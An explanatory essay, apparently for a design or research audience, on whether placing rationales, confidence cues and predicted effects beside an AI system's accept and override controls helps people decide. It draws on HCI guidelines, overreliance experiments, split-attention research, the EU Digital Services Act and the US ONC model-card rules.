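# Explanations beside the accept and override controls: do they help people decide?

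## What does it mean to put an explanation at the point of decision?

Many AI systems recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. A doctor receives a proposed dose, or a programmer receives a coding agent's request to delete a folder, and then accepts or overrides it. Designers must choose where to explain why the system proposes the action, how likely the proposal is to be right, and what will happen next. Under one design principle, all of this belongs on the same screen as the accept and override controls, not in a menu, a settings page or separate documentation. Experiments can test whether explanations in that position help people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, or only make them accept more recommendations.

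Suppose a doctor opens the record of a 74-year-old patient on the antibiotic vancomycin, and the hospital's dosing system recommends cutting the dose to 750 mg once a day. Two buttons, "accept" and "override", appear under the recommendation. In one version of the screen, there are three short lines beside the buttons. The first gives the reason for the change: the patient's kidney function has fallen since yesterday, so the body will clear the drug more slowly. The second gives an 85% chance that the dose is right. The third is a forecast that the level of the drug in the blood will stay within the target range on the new dose but rise above it by tomorrow evening on the old one. The other version of the screen has only the recommendation and the buttons, and the hospital keeps the explanation in a manual on its intranet.

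The line about the kidneys is the *rationale*, the stated reason for a recommendation or request. The 85% is a *confidence cue*, which is a number, word or mark showing how likely the system is to be right in this case. Its usefulness depends on *calibration*, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. In a well-calibrated system, about 85 in 100 recommendations marked 85% should be right. The forecast is the *predicted effect*, a statement of what will happen if the person accepts or overrides. The override button is an *override control*, which is any control that lets a person reject, edit, stop or replace the proposal. A box where the doctor types a different dose is also an override control.

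The *decision point* is the screen and moment at which the doctor does any of this. *Co-location* means showing an explanation on the same screen as the accept and override controls, visible without a further click. A small "Why?" link next to the accept button doesn't count as co-location, because the doctor has to click it to read the explanation.

### How far away an explanation can be

An explanation can also be placed somewhere between the decision screen and the manual. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) developed a way to measure this distance on social media. They recorded 210 cues in the mobile apps of six platforms about why a user was seeing a post or an advertisement, or what the user could do about it. For each cue they counted the *interaction depth*, the number of actions a user needs to take to reach the first explanation, disclosure or control. Most of the cues were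 not on the screen where the user saw the content. The table gives the cues' median depths, with the dose system added as an illustration.

| Placement | Median actions (Guo and Wei) | The same placement in the dose system |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | 0 | Reason printed beside "accept" and "override" |
| Behind a menu or information panel | 2 | Doctor opens a menu on the recommendation and picks "details" |
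| In settings or a dashboard | 4 | Doctor leaves the patient's record for the system's own pages |
| In documentation | 5 | Doctor finds the manual on the intranet |

The click counts would differ in a hospital record system, though their order would probably be the same. The *access cost* also includes the time and attention a person uses, along with the clicks, before they can start reading an explanation. An explanation two clicks away has the same depth at a desk as during a ward round, but reaching it takes different amounts of time and attention.

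The two versions of the dose screen differ in content as well as distance. The manual was written before this patient arrived, so it can contain the general rule that the system lowers doses when kidney function falls, but not the line about her kidneys. A side panel could hold that line word for word. If an experiment compared these two screens and found a difference, nobody could tell whether the placement or the content caused it. A clean test of placement would keep the words the same and move them behind a click.

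### One recommendation or the whole system

In its HAX Toolkit, a library of design patterns for AI products, Microsoft calls an explanation of one specific action or decision a *local explanation*, and an explanation of how the system makes decisions in general a *global explanation* (*Pattern 11B*). The toolkit illustrates both with a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return. For one patient the model predicts no recurrence, and the local explanation in Microsoft's *InterpretML* example lists her attributes in order of their weight in the prediction, with a small tumour and a low degree of malignancy at the top. The global explanation is a plot of how tumour size affects the model's score across patients, in which sizes below 19 push the score towards no recurrence.

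A doctor can check a local explanation against the patient in front of her. If the system used a kidney result from someone else's blood sample, she may notice the error when she reads the rationale. But she cannot learn from the explanation how often the system errs with similar patients, or which conditions its developers left out. That information belongs in the documentation, though a doctor who has read there that the system ignores dialysis still has to remember it when she sees a dialysis patient.

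Designers can show users a general fact about a system at the moment it matters. *Explainability + Trust*, a guidebook chapter from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, gives the example of a running app that previews a route after 6 pm and warns that its recommendations don't account for street lighting. The same limitation applies at noon, but the warning appears when poor lighting could put a runner at risk. It doesn't explain why the app chose the route or give a probability, but it may be more useful than either because the runner learns what to check for herself.

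Microsoft recommends placing a local explanation close to its decision, or grouping the two visually, so that users do not apply it to other decisions. When the system's confidence in a decision is low, Microsoft advises designers to communicate the uncertainty instead of explaining the decision. An explanation can also be wrong about what drove the output. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) describes *faithfulness* as the extent to which an explanation corresponds to the variables that actually affected the model's output. A fluent explanation could cite the patient's kidneys when the model derived the dose from something else, and the doctor could not tell from the screen.

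### Where the principle comes from

The best-known source for advice of this kind, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), does not go as far as the principle. Amershi, Weld and colleagues condensed more than 150 design recommendations into 18 guidelines, then asked 49 design practitioners to look for applications and violations of each one in 20 popular products. Several of the guidelines are relevant to the dose screen, and two of these cover most of what an override control does. Guideline 8 is to make unwanted AI services easy to dismiss or ignore, and Guideline 9 is to make it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong.

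The guidelines on explanation fit the principle less well. Under Guideline 11, users should be able to "access an explanation of why the AI system behaved as it did", which a link to a help page could satisfy. Guideline 2 concerns how often the system as a whole may make mistakes, whereas the 85% on the dose screen applies to one dose. Guideline 16 covers only consequences for the AI's own future behaviour. In the paper's example, a social network tells users that hiding an advertisement will change which ones they see later. The level of vancomycin in a patient's blood is outside its scope. Deriving the principle from these guidelines therefore requires specifying where the explanation appears, narrowing Guideline 2 to the single case and widening Guideline 16 to effects outside the software.

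Guideline 11 was among the most violated in the study, although few practitioners thought it irrelevant to their product. One accepted a navigation app's subtext, "Fastest Route", as a sufficient explanation. Another objected that an app called its suggestion the "best route" without giving criteria. Amershi and colleagues tested whether designers could understand the guidelines and recognise them in products, but not whether people who used a compliant product made better decisions.

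Microsoft's later design patterns come closer to addressing the point of decision. *Pattern 16D* (2021), on explaining consequences in help pages, says that documentation should "complement, not replace" messages before or after the user acts. It lists as pitfalls that some users might not read documentation and that it is hard to find when they need it. *Pattern 16A* recommends messages before the user acts when the stakes are high or the action is hard to undo. The interruption should match the severity of the consequences, from a quiet indicator for lesser ones to a dialogue box that halts the work for severe ones.

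Microsoft's page on *Guideline 11* also raises the main objection. It tells designers to apply the guideline judiciously, because the mere presence of an explanation has been shown to increase trust and may lead people to rely on the system too much. Google's reservation is about how much to explain at once. Google PAIR recommends giving reasons in the moment "when appropriate", and supplementing them during onboarding and outside the product. Google's *Helping people understand AI* gives the reason for spreading explanations out, which is that AI systems are often too complex to explain completely in a single moment. This seems right, and it limits how much a designer should put beside the buttons, but it doesn't settle which information to include.

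Current guidance for AI agents, systems that carry out chains of actions on their own, reserves explanations at the point of decision for high-stakes actions. In *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* (April 2026), Victor Yocco, a user experience researcher at the software company ServiceNow, sorts an agent's actions by their impact and by whether anyone can reverse them. Before deleting a server, the agent should pause, explain what it is about to do and require confirmation. It can move a sales lead to another list without asking, provided it notifies the user and offers an undo button. Renaming a file needs only a log entry. Yocco would give only a minority of actions an explanation and a confirmation button, because prompts for everything would tire people out.

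Yocco's evidence consists of cases from practice. In one, an insurer's claims tool displayed "Calculating Claim Status" while users waited. The team replaced this with messages naming the step under way, such as the review of the police report. The wait was no shorter, but users regained their confidence. That is weak evidence that they became better at catching wrong assessments.

### What makes an explanation actionable

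Researchers who want explanations to do more than satisfy users often ask that they be *actionable*, but they mean different things by the word. In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, Mansi and Riedl (2023) proposed judging an explanation by the actions a user can take in response. They included three kinds of action, which are changing a belief, interacting with the interface, and doing something outside the system, such as asking a colleague for help.

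With Kim, they later used this scheme in interviews with nine doctors and five teachers. The doctors looked at a mock health record in which an AI system recommended drug doses, and thought aloud about what they would do with each piece of information. From the interviews, Mansi and colleagues catalogued 12 categories of information and 60 actions that rely on them. They also distinguished between output, decision and outcome, which people easily confuse. For example, the system recommends 30 mg of penicillin (the output), the doctor prescribes 50 mg (the decision), and the patient's pain subsides (the outcome). The distinction matters for scoring because a sound decision can precede a bad outcome.

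The catalogue includes too much as an action to show whether explanations help people decide. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, answered, "I think I would trust the application more." The study counts this as an action, and would do so even if the dose were wrong. It was designed to collect possible actions, and its mock screen did not respond to clicks, so it did not measure whether anyone chose a better dose.

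*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire to measure actionability. It uses a narrower definition, in which an explanation is actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. The definition is meant for people affected by a decision, such as an applicant turned down by a bank's model. Users rate seven statements, including that the information is clear, that it helps them understand the reasons, and that it lets them identify at least one feasible action and break an action into explicit steps.

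The team tested the tool with 165 online workers, using imaginary cases about loans and about employees likely to resign. The workers saw three types of explanation. A *prototypical* explanation presents a typical case from the data. A *counterfactual* one shows what would have to differ for the result to change, such as a lower debt. A *directive* one adds what to do to bring that change about. When asked to pick the more actionable of two explanations, workers in both settings picked directive ones more often than counterfactual ones, and counterfactual ones more often than prototypical ones.

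Directive explanations had a smaller lead on the questionnaire. They scored significantly higher than counterfactual ones on explicit steps in both settings, and on understanding the reasons in the loan cases. The two did not differ significantly on the other statements, including the one about finding a feasible action. One participant supposed that the average person already knows how to improve a credit score. Singh and colleagues point out that these ratings measure *perceived* actionability, since nobody in the study had a real decision to change.

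Applying the result to the dose screen raises another difficulty. The loan applicant wants a different decision and needs to know how to get it. But the doctor has to judge whether to accept the recommendation, and a clear instruction is as easy to follow when it is wrong as when it is right. Here, an *actionable explanation* is one that a person uses to decide better, not merely one that they look at or like.

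### Three tests and a hundred recommendations

Studies often measure less than that definition requires. The easiest test is whether people notice the explanation, which a researcher can check by tracking their eyes or quizzing them afterwards. A harder test is whether the explanation changes decisions, which requires a comparison group that doesn't see it. The test that matters is whether it improves decisions. For this, a researcher must know which recommendations were right and count the right and wrong ones separately, to distinguish *overreliance* (accepting a wrong recommendation) from *underreliance* (rejecting a right one).

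A made-up example shows why the separate counts matter. Suppose the dose system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Doctors using interface A accept 70 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. With interface B, which puts a persuasive rationale beside the buttons, they accept 76 right ones and 17 wrong ones. The example treats every rejection of a wrong dose as a correct decision, which is generous because the doctors would still have to find the right dose.

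| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 82% | 93% |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 79% |
| Underreliance (share of the 80 right ones rejected) | 12.5% | 5% |
| Overreliance (share of the 20 wrong ones accepted) | 60% | 85% |

Doctors make 70 correct acceptances and 8 correct rejections with interface A, and 76 and 3 with interface B. A hospital that tracked acceptance would be pleased with B, and one that tracked accuracy would see it rise from 78% to 79%. But doctors using B stop three wrong doses instead of eight, and they are worse at telling good advice from bad. They accept right recommendations only 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 27.5 points for doctors using A. A doctor who accepted everything without looking would be 80% accurate, better than either group, but would have an overreliance of 100%.

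B does spare six patients the needless rejection of a right dose, so the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong dose does more than 1.2 times the harm of rejecting a right one, the five additional wrong acceptances outweigh the six rejections avoided, and A is the better interface. B's lead in accuracy also depends on how good the system is. If the doctors' habits stayed the same but the system were right only half the time, A would give about 64% correct decisions and B 55%. The two interfaces are equally accurate when the system is right about 77% of the time, so B's advantage in the table would vanish if the system got slightly worse.

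*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found this problem in their measures. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, but neither measure shows whether people relied on the advice when they should have. Only 13 reported overreliance, and only eight reported underreliance. Trust questionnaires don't show this either, because people may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, and may rely on one they distrust when they have no choice.

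Even separate counts don't show whether the advice changed the decision. A doctor who accepts a wrong dose may have been misled, or may have been about to prescribe that dose anyway. To tell these cases apart, 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide first, then showed them the advice and let them revise. Researchers can then count, among the cases where the person and the AI disagreed, how often people switched when the advice was right and how often they kept their own answer when it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that this two-step design has become standard in recent studies. It measures reliance more precisely but is less realistic, because on the ward the recommendation and accept button are usually on the screen before the doctor has chosen a dose.

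## Why would distance from the button matter?

A rationale contains the same words whether it appears beside the accept button or two clicks away. If its position changes a doctor's decision, it must be because she reads it more often or can compare it more easily with the rest of her screen. Psychologists have studied both possibilities, mostly with tasks that involve no AI.

### What a click costs

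Even one click can stop people from looking something up. In *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, Gray and Fu (2004) had 72 students program a simulated video recorder to record television shows. A window below the recorder gave each show's start time, end time, day and channel. One group could always see these details. For a second group, grey boxes covered the details, and students had to click a box to see what was underneath. A third group memorised the details and passed a test on them before each attempt. Students repeated each show until they had programmed it correctly twice in a row, so a careless error made the task take longer.

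Gray and Fu estimated that glancing at a visible detail takes about half a second, recalling something half-remembered takes half a second to a second, and moving the mouse and clicking takes 1 to 1.5 seconds. They theorize that people use the quickest source without thinking about it, and treat a second of remembering the same as a second of moving the mouse. A glance is usually as quick as memory when the details are visible, but memory is quicker when a box covers them, even though it may be wrong.

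The students with grey boxes opened them only 1.31 times per correctly programmed show. They hardly ever opened one while entering a setting, or straight afterwards to check it. In a second experiment, Gray and Fu tracked the eyes of eight students who could see the details, and these students consulted them 4.3 times as often, though this ratio is rough because it compares glances with clicks. The evidence on errors is weaker. Students with grey boxes made the most errors, but not significantly more than the group with visible details, and the students who had memorised all the details did best. The experiments therefore support the claim that people look less often when looking takes a little extra effort, but not that they decide worse as a result.

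*The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, by Gray, Sims and colleagues, contrasts the theory that people trade memory against movement second for second with a rival view, that people will make a larger physical effort to save a smaller mental one. If the rival view is right, a click should deter people less.

A doctor who doesn't read the rationale on the dose screen relies on her memory of earlier ones. If kidneys were the reason for the last nine reductions, she will assume they are the reason for this one, and she will usually be right. She can also accept a dose without knowing the reason for it, whereas the students could not program the recorder without a channel number. A hidden rationale may therefore go unread more often than a hidden channel number.

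Getting to information also often takes more effort than a single click. Morgan, Patrick and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Memory after Interruption*, give opening documents and e-mails as everyday examples. A manual on the hospital's intranet is a similar case.

### Holding one half while looking for the other

Opening an explanation can hide the information a person needs to check it against. If the vancomycin rationale is in a panel that covers the laboratory results, the doctor reads that kidney function has fallen since yesterday, closes the panel, finds the two results and compares them with the sentence from memory. If she forgets whether it said "since yesterday" or "since admission", she has to reopen the panel. When the sentence is next to the results, she can compare them without opening or closing anything.

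Researchers who study learning call the harm from separating related information the *split-attention effect*. *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?* (Zhang, de Koning and Paas, 2024) gives the usual explanation, which comes from cognitive load theory. Working memory is small, and a learner who has to search a picture for the part that matches a text uses some of it on the search, which leaves less for understanding. The improvement from placing related words and pictures close together is called the *spatial contiguity effect*.

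Schroeder and Cenkci's *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (2018) pooled 58 comparisons with 2,426 learners and found an effect of g = 0.63 in favour of integrated layouts. Here g is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, so the average learner with an integrated layout would outscore about 74% of learners with a separated one. An earlier meta-analysis of 37 effects by Ginns (2006) found an effect of 0.72.

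The results differ greatly between conditions, which the average doesn't show. Clearing House Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2019), a German review, written for teachers, of the 2018 meta-analysis, breaks the results down by condition.

| Condition | Comparisons | Effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Worksheets | 28 | 0.80 |
| Computer-based material | 20 | 0.50 |
| Static pictures | 48 | 0.68 |
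| Interactive pictures | 5 | 0.24 |
| Text and picture do not repeat each other | 28 | 0.74 |
| Picture makes sense without the text | 4 | 0.26 (not significant) |

A hospital record is on a computer and usually interactive, so the smaller numbers are the better guide, although two of them rest on only four or five comparisons. The doctor's training matters too. *Evidence-based teaching*, a 2026 review for medical educators, describes an *expertise reversal effect*, in which design advice that helps beginners stops helping people who know the subject well. It includes split attention among the affected principles. Zhang and colleagues add that the effect tends to appear when the material is complex, and three short lines about a dose are not complex.

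Several recent experiments found that separating text from pictures had no effect on learning. Zhang and colleagues gave 146 university students a text and picture about the kidney's filtering units, either integrated or separated, and either large or small on the screen. Neither layout nor size significantly affected what the students remembered or understood. Pouw and colleagues (2019), in *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect*, varied the distance between text and picture. In one experiment, people took longer to combine the two when they were further apart. In another, with realistic learning materials, people looked back and forth less when text and picture were separate but learned just as much, and moving the two even further apart made no difference.

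Other recent evidence is more favourable. *Spatial proximity effects on cognitive processing of multimedia learning among college students*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, found that students answered more accurately when the text was near the image. But the effects in this literature may have been larger in its early years. *A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research*, which covers 181 studies by one of the field's leading researchers, found an average effect of 0.37 across all his design principles, with slightly smaller effects in later years.

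The explanation from working memory is also in doubt. In *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, Schroeder and Cenkci (2020) reviewed 41 comparisons that had measured mental load and found no compelling evidence that integrated layouts reduce it. They suggest that these layouts may instead encourage people to connect the two sources, which would fit the eye movements that Pouw and colleagues recorded. This may be the more interesting possibility for the dose screen, because a doctor who looks back and forth between a rationale and a laboratory result is checking the rationale. But all these studies tested what people learned from correct material, not whether they would notice that a text was wrong.

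### What should be next to what

Designers of aircraft displays have a more selective rule, the *proximity compatibility principle*. Wickens and Carswell (1995), in *The Proximity Compatibility Principle*, say that displays serving a common task or mental operation should be close together in "perceptual space". Displays can be close in this sense by being near each other on the screen or by sharing a colour. Andre and Wickens (1989), in *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display*, studied both in displays of aircraft stall conditions. Whether a wing stalls depends on several quantities together, such as airspeed and bank angle, so a pilot has to combine them. But when a pilot only wants to read the fuel level, the neighbouring dials are clutter.

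The doctor has to compare the rationale with the kidney results, and the predicted drug level on the new dose with the level on the old one. The accept button contains nothing to compare. *Applying the proximity compatibility and the control-display compatibility principles*, a study of engineering software, treats the arrangement of controls under a separate principle, that people should be able to tell controls apart easily.

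The proximity principle therefore supports putting the rationale next to the evidence, and next to the buttons only if the evidence is there too. This differs slightly from co-location, which a screen could satisfy by printing the reason beside "accept" while leaving the laboratory results in another tab. The doctor could then read the reason without a click but would have to switch tabs to check it.

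### Is checking worth the effort?

In many earlier experiments, people accepted as much wrong advice with an explanation as without one. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking the explanation had been about as much work as doing the task. If an AI system estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists the calories in each ingredient, checking the list is hardly easier than guessing the total. Accepting the estimate without checking it may then be reasonable. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously.

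The team tested the idea with mazes, in five studies with 731 online workers. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. In the main studies, the suggestion was right about 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could find the error.

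In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, on a 50 × 50 grid, it reduced overreliance. Solving a maze that size alone is slow, and following a highlighted line is much quicker. Accuracy also rose, so people were not just rejecting more suggestions, right and wrong alike.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlight with a written list of moves beside the maze, such as "left, left, up, right". The list described the same path, but people accepted more wrong exits with it than with the highlight in both medium and large mazes. At every level of difficulty, the list did no better than showing no explanation. However, the highlight was on the maze and the list was next to it, so people using the list had to split their attention and carry each move from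 the text to the maze. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the distance.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when errors were more obvious. In an exploratory study with large mazes, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also led 114 workers to accept fewer wrong suggestions.

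The last study measured how much an explanation was worth to people. Workers repeatedly chose between solving a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and solving it for fewer credits with both the suggestion and an explanation. The lower pay was adjusted after each choice until it approached the amount at which they valued the two options equally. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written list.

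These results are good evidence that effort matters, but mazes suit the theory unusually well because a path through a wall is much easier to spot than a false sentence about a patient's kidneys. The team had first tried the idea with questions about Wikipedia passages, but saw no large effect and stopped early. They suspect the task was too easy, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text for the answer. In pilot studies, small changes to the interface, such as adding a progress bar, also altered the results.

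### A model of when people read

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort of using an explanation that was already on the screen. The effort of reaching one should enter the same calculation. The following inequality adds it. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data. A person consults an explanation when

**q × d × L > r + a**

The left side is the expected benefit of reading the explanation. It is the product of *q*, the person's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, *d*, the chance that reading the explanation would expose the error, and *L*, the loss avoided by catching it. The right side is the time and effort needed to read the explanation (*r*) and to get to it (*a*).

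Suppose a programmer thinks one in 20 of a coding agent's edits is wrong (q = 0.05). Reading the explanations would reveal half of the wrong edits (d = 0.5), and she spends 200 seconds on rework whenever she accepts a wrong one. The expected benefit of reading an explanation is 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = 5 seconds.

| Explanation | Beside the buttons (a = 0) | Behind a menu (a = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds to read | Costs 4 seconds: she reads it | Costs 10 seconds: she skips it |
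| 15 seconds to read | Costs 15 seconds: she skips it | Costs 21 seconds: she skips it |

Over 1,000 edits, reading the short explanation every time would take 4,000 seconds and save 5,000 seconds of rework. Reading the long one would save the same 5,000 seconds but take 15,000, so she is right to skip it, at least if only her own time matters.

Placement changes her behaviour only when the benefit of reading falls between *r* and *r* + *a*. Here the benefit is 5 seconds, one second more than the 4-second explanation takes to read. Gray and Fu estimate that clicking a familiar spot takes half a second to a second longer than a glance, so one quick click might not put her off, but a menu that loads slowly would. If she lost 2,000 seconds to a wrong edit instead of 200, the benefit would be 50 seconds and she would read either explanation in either place.

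People have less reason to read explanations when a system makes fewer errors. If only one edit in 100 were wrong and the programmer knew that rate, the benefit of reading would fall to one second, and she would skip even the short explanation beside the button. She would then be less likely to catch each remaining error.

Co-location lowers only *a*, so it cannot make a long explanation worth reading, nor one that looks equally convincing whether the advice is right or wrong. In the second case *d* is zero, and a programmer who knows this has no reason to read the explanation, wherever it appears. If she overestimates *d*, moving it closer would make her read it more often without improving her decisions. If the model is right, co-location should help most when the explanation is short, the advice is wrong often enough to be worth checking, and the explanation makes errors easy to see.

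The model counts only the benefit of catching wrong advice, but an explanation can also persuade someone to accept correct advice they were about to reject, or put them off correct advice they should have accepted. It treats the loss as the reader's own, but when a doctor accepts a wrong dose, most of the loss falls on the patient. It also assumes that reaching an explanation takes no effort if it is on the screen, but people skip even visible explanations, and every line a designer adds beside the buttons makes the others harder to find.

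Distance from the button might matter because an explanation could persuade people who barely read it. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations containing no information increased trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. They also cite a study in which people were more likely to agree to a request to use a photocopier when it included the empty reason "because I have to make copies". An explanation beside the buttons would expose every user to this kind of influence, while one behind a menu would reach only those who looked for it. In the maze study, people who saw written lists of lefts and rights accepted no more wrong exits than people who saw no explanation, so the lists did not have this effect. But such lists are not very persuasive, and a fluent sentence about a patient's kidneys might be more so.

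## Where do products and laws place explanations now?

One slow menu may be enough to stop people from reading an explanation, and most explanations on social media are at least that far away. Guo and Wei counted how many explanations the platforms place at each point on their scale of distance, which runs from the screen to the documentation.

### Social media feeds

Guo and Wei searched the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn for cues about what the platforms' algorithms had done. Each cue also had to give a reason or source, a path to more information, or an action the user could take. They checked the feeds, the settings, and the menus and information panels on posts and advertisements, and saved screenshots of each cue and the steps needed to reach it. They found 210 cues of 74 distinct types. Of the cues, 114 concerned recommended posts, 67 concerned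 advertisements, and 29 concerned what the researchers call governance, such as a notice that the platform has enforced a policy.

They then coded each cue on three sets of attributes. *Design form* covers where the cue appears, whether it is always visible and how many actions it takes to reach. *Information content* covers what kind of claim the cue makes, how specific that claim is, and whether the user can trace it to a history, log or public archive. *User agency* covers what the user can do in response, including any way to contest the decision, and whether the cue states what the action will change. Guo and Wei logged the ambiguous cases but do not report how often two coders agreed.

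| | All cues (210) | Recommendations (114) | Advertising (67) | Governance (29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible where the user sees the content | 38 (18%) | 10 (9%) | 24 (36%) | 4 (14%) |
| Traceable to a history, log or archive | 29 (14%) | 8 (7%) | 17 (25%) | 4 (14%) |
| Offers a way to contest the decision | 11 (5%) | 2 (2%) | 0 | 9 (31%) |

Of the remaining 172 cues, users had to open a menu or information panel to see 103, go to settings or a dashboard for 50, and find a documentation page for 19. Advertising accounts for 24 of the 38 visible cues, and without it the visible share falls to about 10%. Some visible cues may also explain very little, because a label such as "Sponsored" identifies a post as an advertisement without explaining why this user received it.

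Only 9% of the cues were both visible and actionable. Guo and Wei call a cue actionable if it offers an action, whether or not it improves anyone's decision. Based on their percentages, about half of the visible cues and about 44% of the hidden ones offered an action, so the platforms were only slightly more likely to attach a control to an explanation that users could see.

Statements of consequences were just as rare, at 9% of all cues. Among the cues that offered an action, 86% did not state its effect. Someone who taps "see less" on a running video usually can't tell whether this hides that one video or everything about running, or whether it lasts for a day or for good. Whether such statements help people choose is a matter for experiments.

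Guo and Wei warn against treating these percentages as stable estimates, because interfaces differ by region, device and account, and platforms often test new versions. The 18% is a share of cues, and posts without a cue were not in the sample, so it doesn't show how often posts come with an explanation. Guo and Wei also didn't measure what users understood or did, or check whether the stated reasons were true. Unlike the dose screen, a feed has no accept button, and a user accepts a recommended video by watching it.

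Guo and Wei call it *compliance by displacement* when a platform technically provides an explanation but puts it somewhere that takes effort to reach. Whether this is actually compliance depends on what the law requires.

### European law on feeds

A law can require that an explanation exist somewhere, that users can reach it from the screen they are on, or that it appear beside the control. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, sets different requirements for explaining advertisements and recommendations.

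Article 26 covers advertisements. For each one, users must be able to tell in real time that it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, and who paid for it if that is someone else. The Act mentions prominent markings, so at least the label belongs on the screen. The explanation of the targeting can be elsewhere, as long as users can reach it directly and easily from the advertisement. It must cover the main parameters used to select them and how to change those parameters where they can be changed. A "Why this ad?" link can satisfy this requirement.

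For recommended posts, Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main parameters in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. This is documentation, at the far end of Guo and Wei's scale, and it can be the same for every user. A platform could explain that it ranks videos by viewing history and the accounts a person follows without telling users why a particular video appeared.

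The article is stricter about the control than about the explanation. If a platform offers several ways of ranking posts, such as a personalised feed and a chronological one, users must be able to switch between them at any time. The switch must be directly and easily accessible from the part of the interface where the posts are ranked. A feed can therefore comply in the same way as the dose screen whose explanation is in an intranet manual, by keeping the control close at hand and the reason for using it elsewhere.

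The Act doesn't specify how many taps "directly and easily" allows. Guo and Wei propose that auditors measure interaction depth, which would give a regulator something to count. A platform could easily defend a switch one tap from the feed, but not one that takes four actions to reach through the settings.

Guo and Wei found that advertising cues were four times as likely to be visible as recommendation cues, which fits the Act rather well. But they attribute part of the difference to advertising's better-established disclosure systems and public archives. They did not compare the apps before and after the Act, so the match may be a coincidence.

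### Model cards in American health records

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has required explanations in health records but has decided to stop doing so. This federal agency certifies record software, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programmes.

HTI-1, a rule that ONC issued in 2024, required this software to give users facts called *source attributes* about its decision-support tools. The rule required 31 of them for a predictive tool such as a sepsis alert, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about AI in medicine, explains. The attributes included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, the data it learned from and how well it performed. Such a list is a *model card*, which people often compare to a nutrition label.

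HTI-1 let developers link to the model card instead of showing it on the screen where a clinician made a decision. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a society for health technology professionals, the card had to be available to end users "via direct display, drill down, or link out". Displaying the attributes to clinicians at the point of care was therefore only one way to comply, although Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes it as a requirement.

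Even if the model card had been displayed directly, the dose screen would not have shown a rationale for a patient's dose, because a model card is a global explanation, the same for every patient. The card for a vancomycin system might state that the developers tested it only on adults not on dialysis.

### Why ONC dropped the requirement

In December 2025 ONC proposed removing the model card requirement as part of a larger deregulatory rule, HTI-5 (Federal Register, 2025). One reason it gave was a January 2025 presidential order to review actions that agencies had taken under an earlier, revoked order on AI safety. ONC had proposed the source attributes more than six months before the earlier order, but acknowledged that its proposal and that order shared many aims.

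Its other reasons concerned usefulness and cost. Software developers had told ONC that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to engage with source attributes while caring for patients. ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute, or that the requirement had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on its own data. In HTI-1, it had estimated that transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis detection alone by helping hospitals choose more accurate models. It now concluded that such benefits were not appearing. Developers also complained that the requirement applied to certified record software but not to other companies with similar AI tools. ONC replied that it lacked the legal power to treat them all alike.

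The remark about a single doctor describes a lack of published evidence, not a measured count of zero. ONC cited no usage logs. Its source on clinicians' time was a letter from the EHR Association, whose members make record software and had to bear the cost of the requirement. Less than a year had passed since the first hospitals received software with the new function. Neither the proposal nor the surveys its critics cited give a figure for how often clinicians open a model card.

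A true figure close to zero would be unsurprising for a general document behind a link. A busy doctor might be right to skip it, because a description of the training data will rarely tell her whether tonight's dose is wrong. Skipping it would be poor evidence that she would also ignore one line about her patient's kidneys beside the accept button.

### Who reads a model card

Critics of the proposal mostly defended model cards as a tool for hospitals choosing software. In a letter from the state's attorney general, the California Department of Justice (2026) argued that if clinicians struggle with the cards, ONC should revise them instead of abolishing them. It cited its inquiry into healthcare algorithms, begun in 2022, in which many hospitals said they bought tools from outside vendors, relied on the vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased, and had little insight into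 the models. It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of the more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important.

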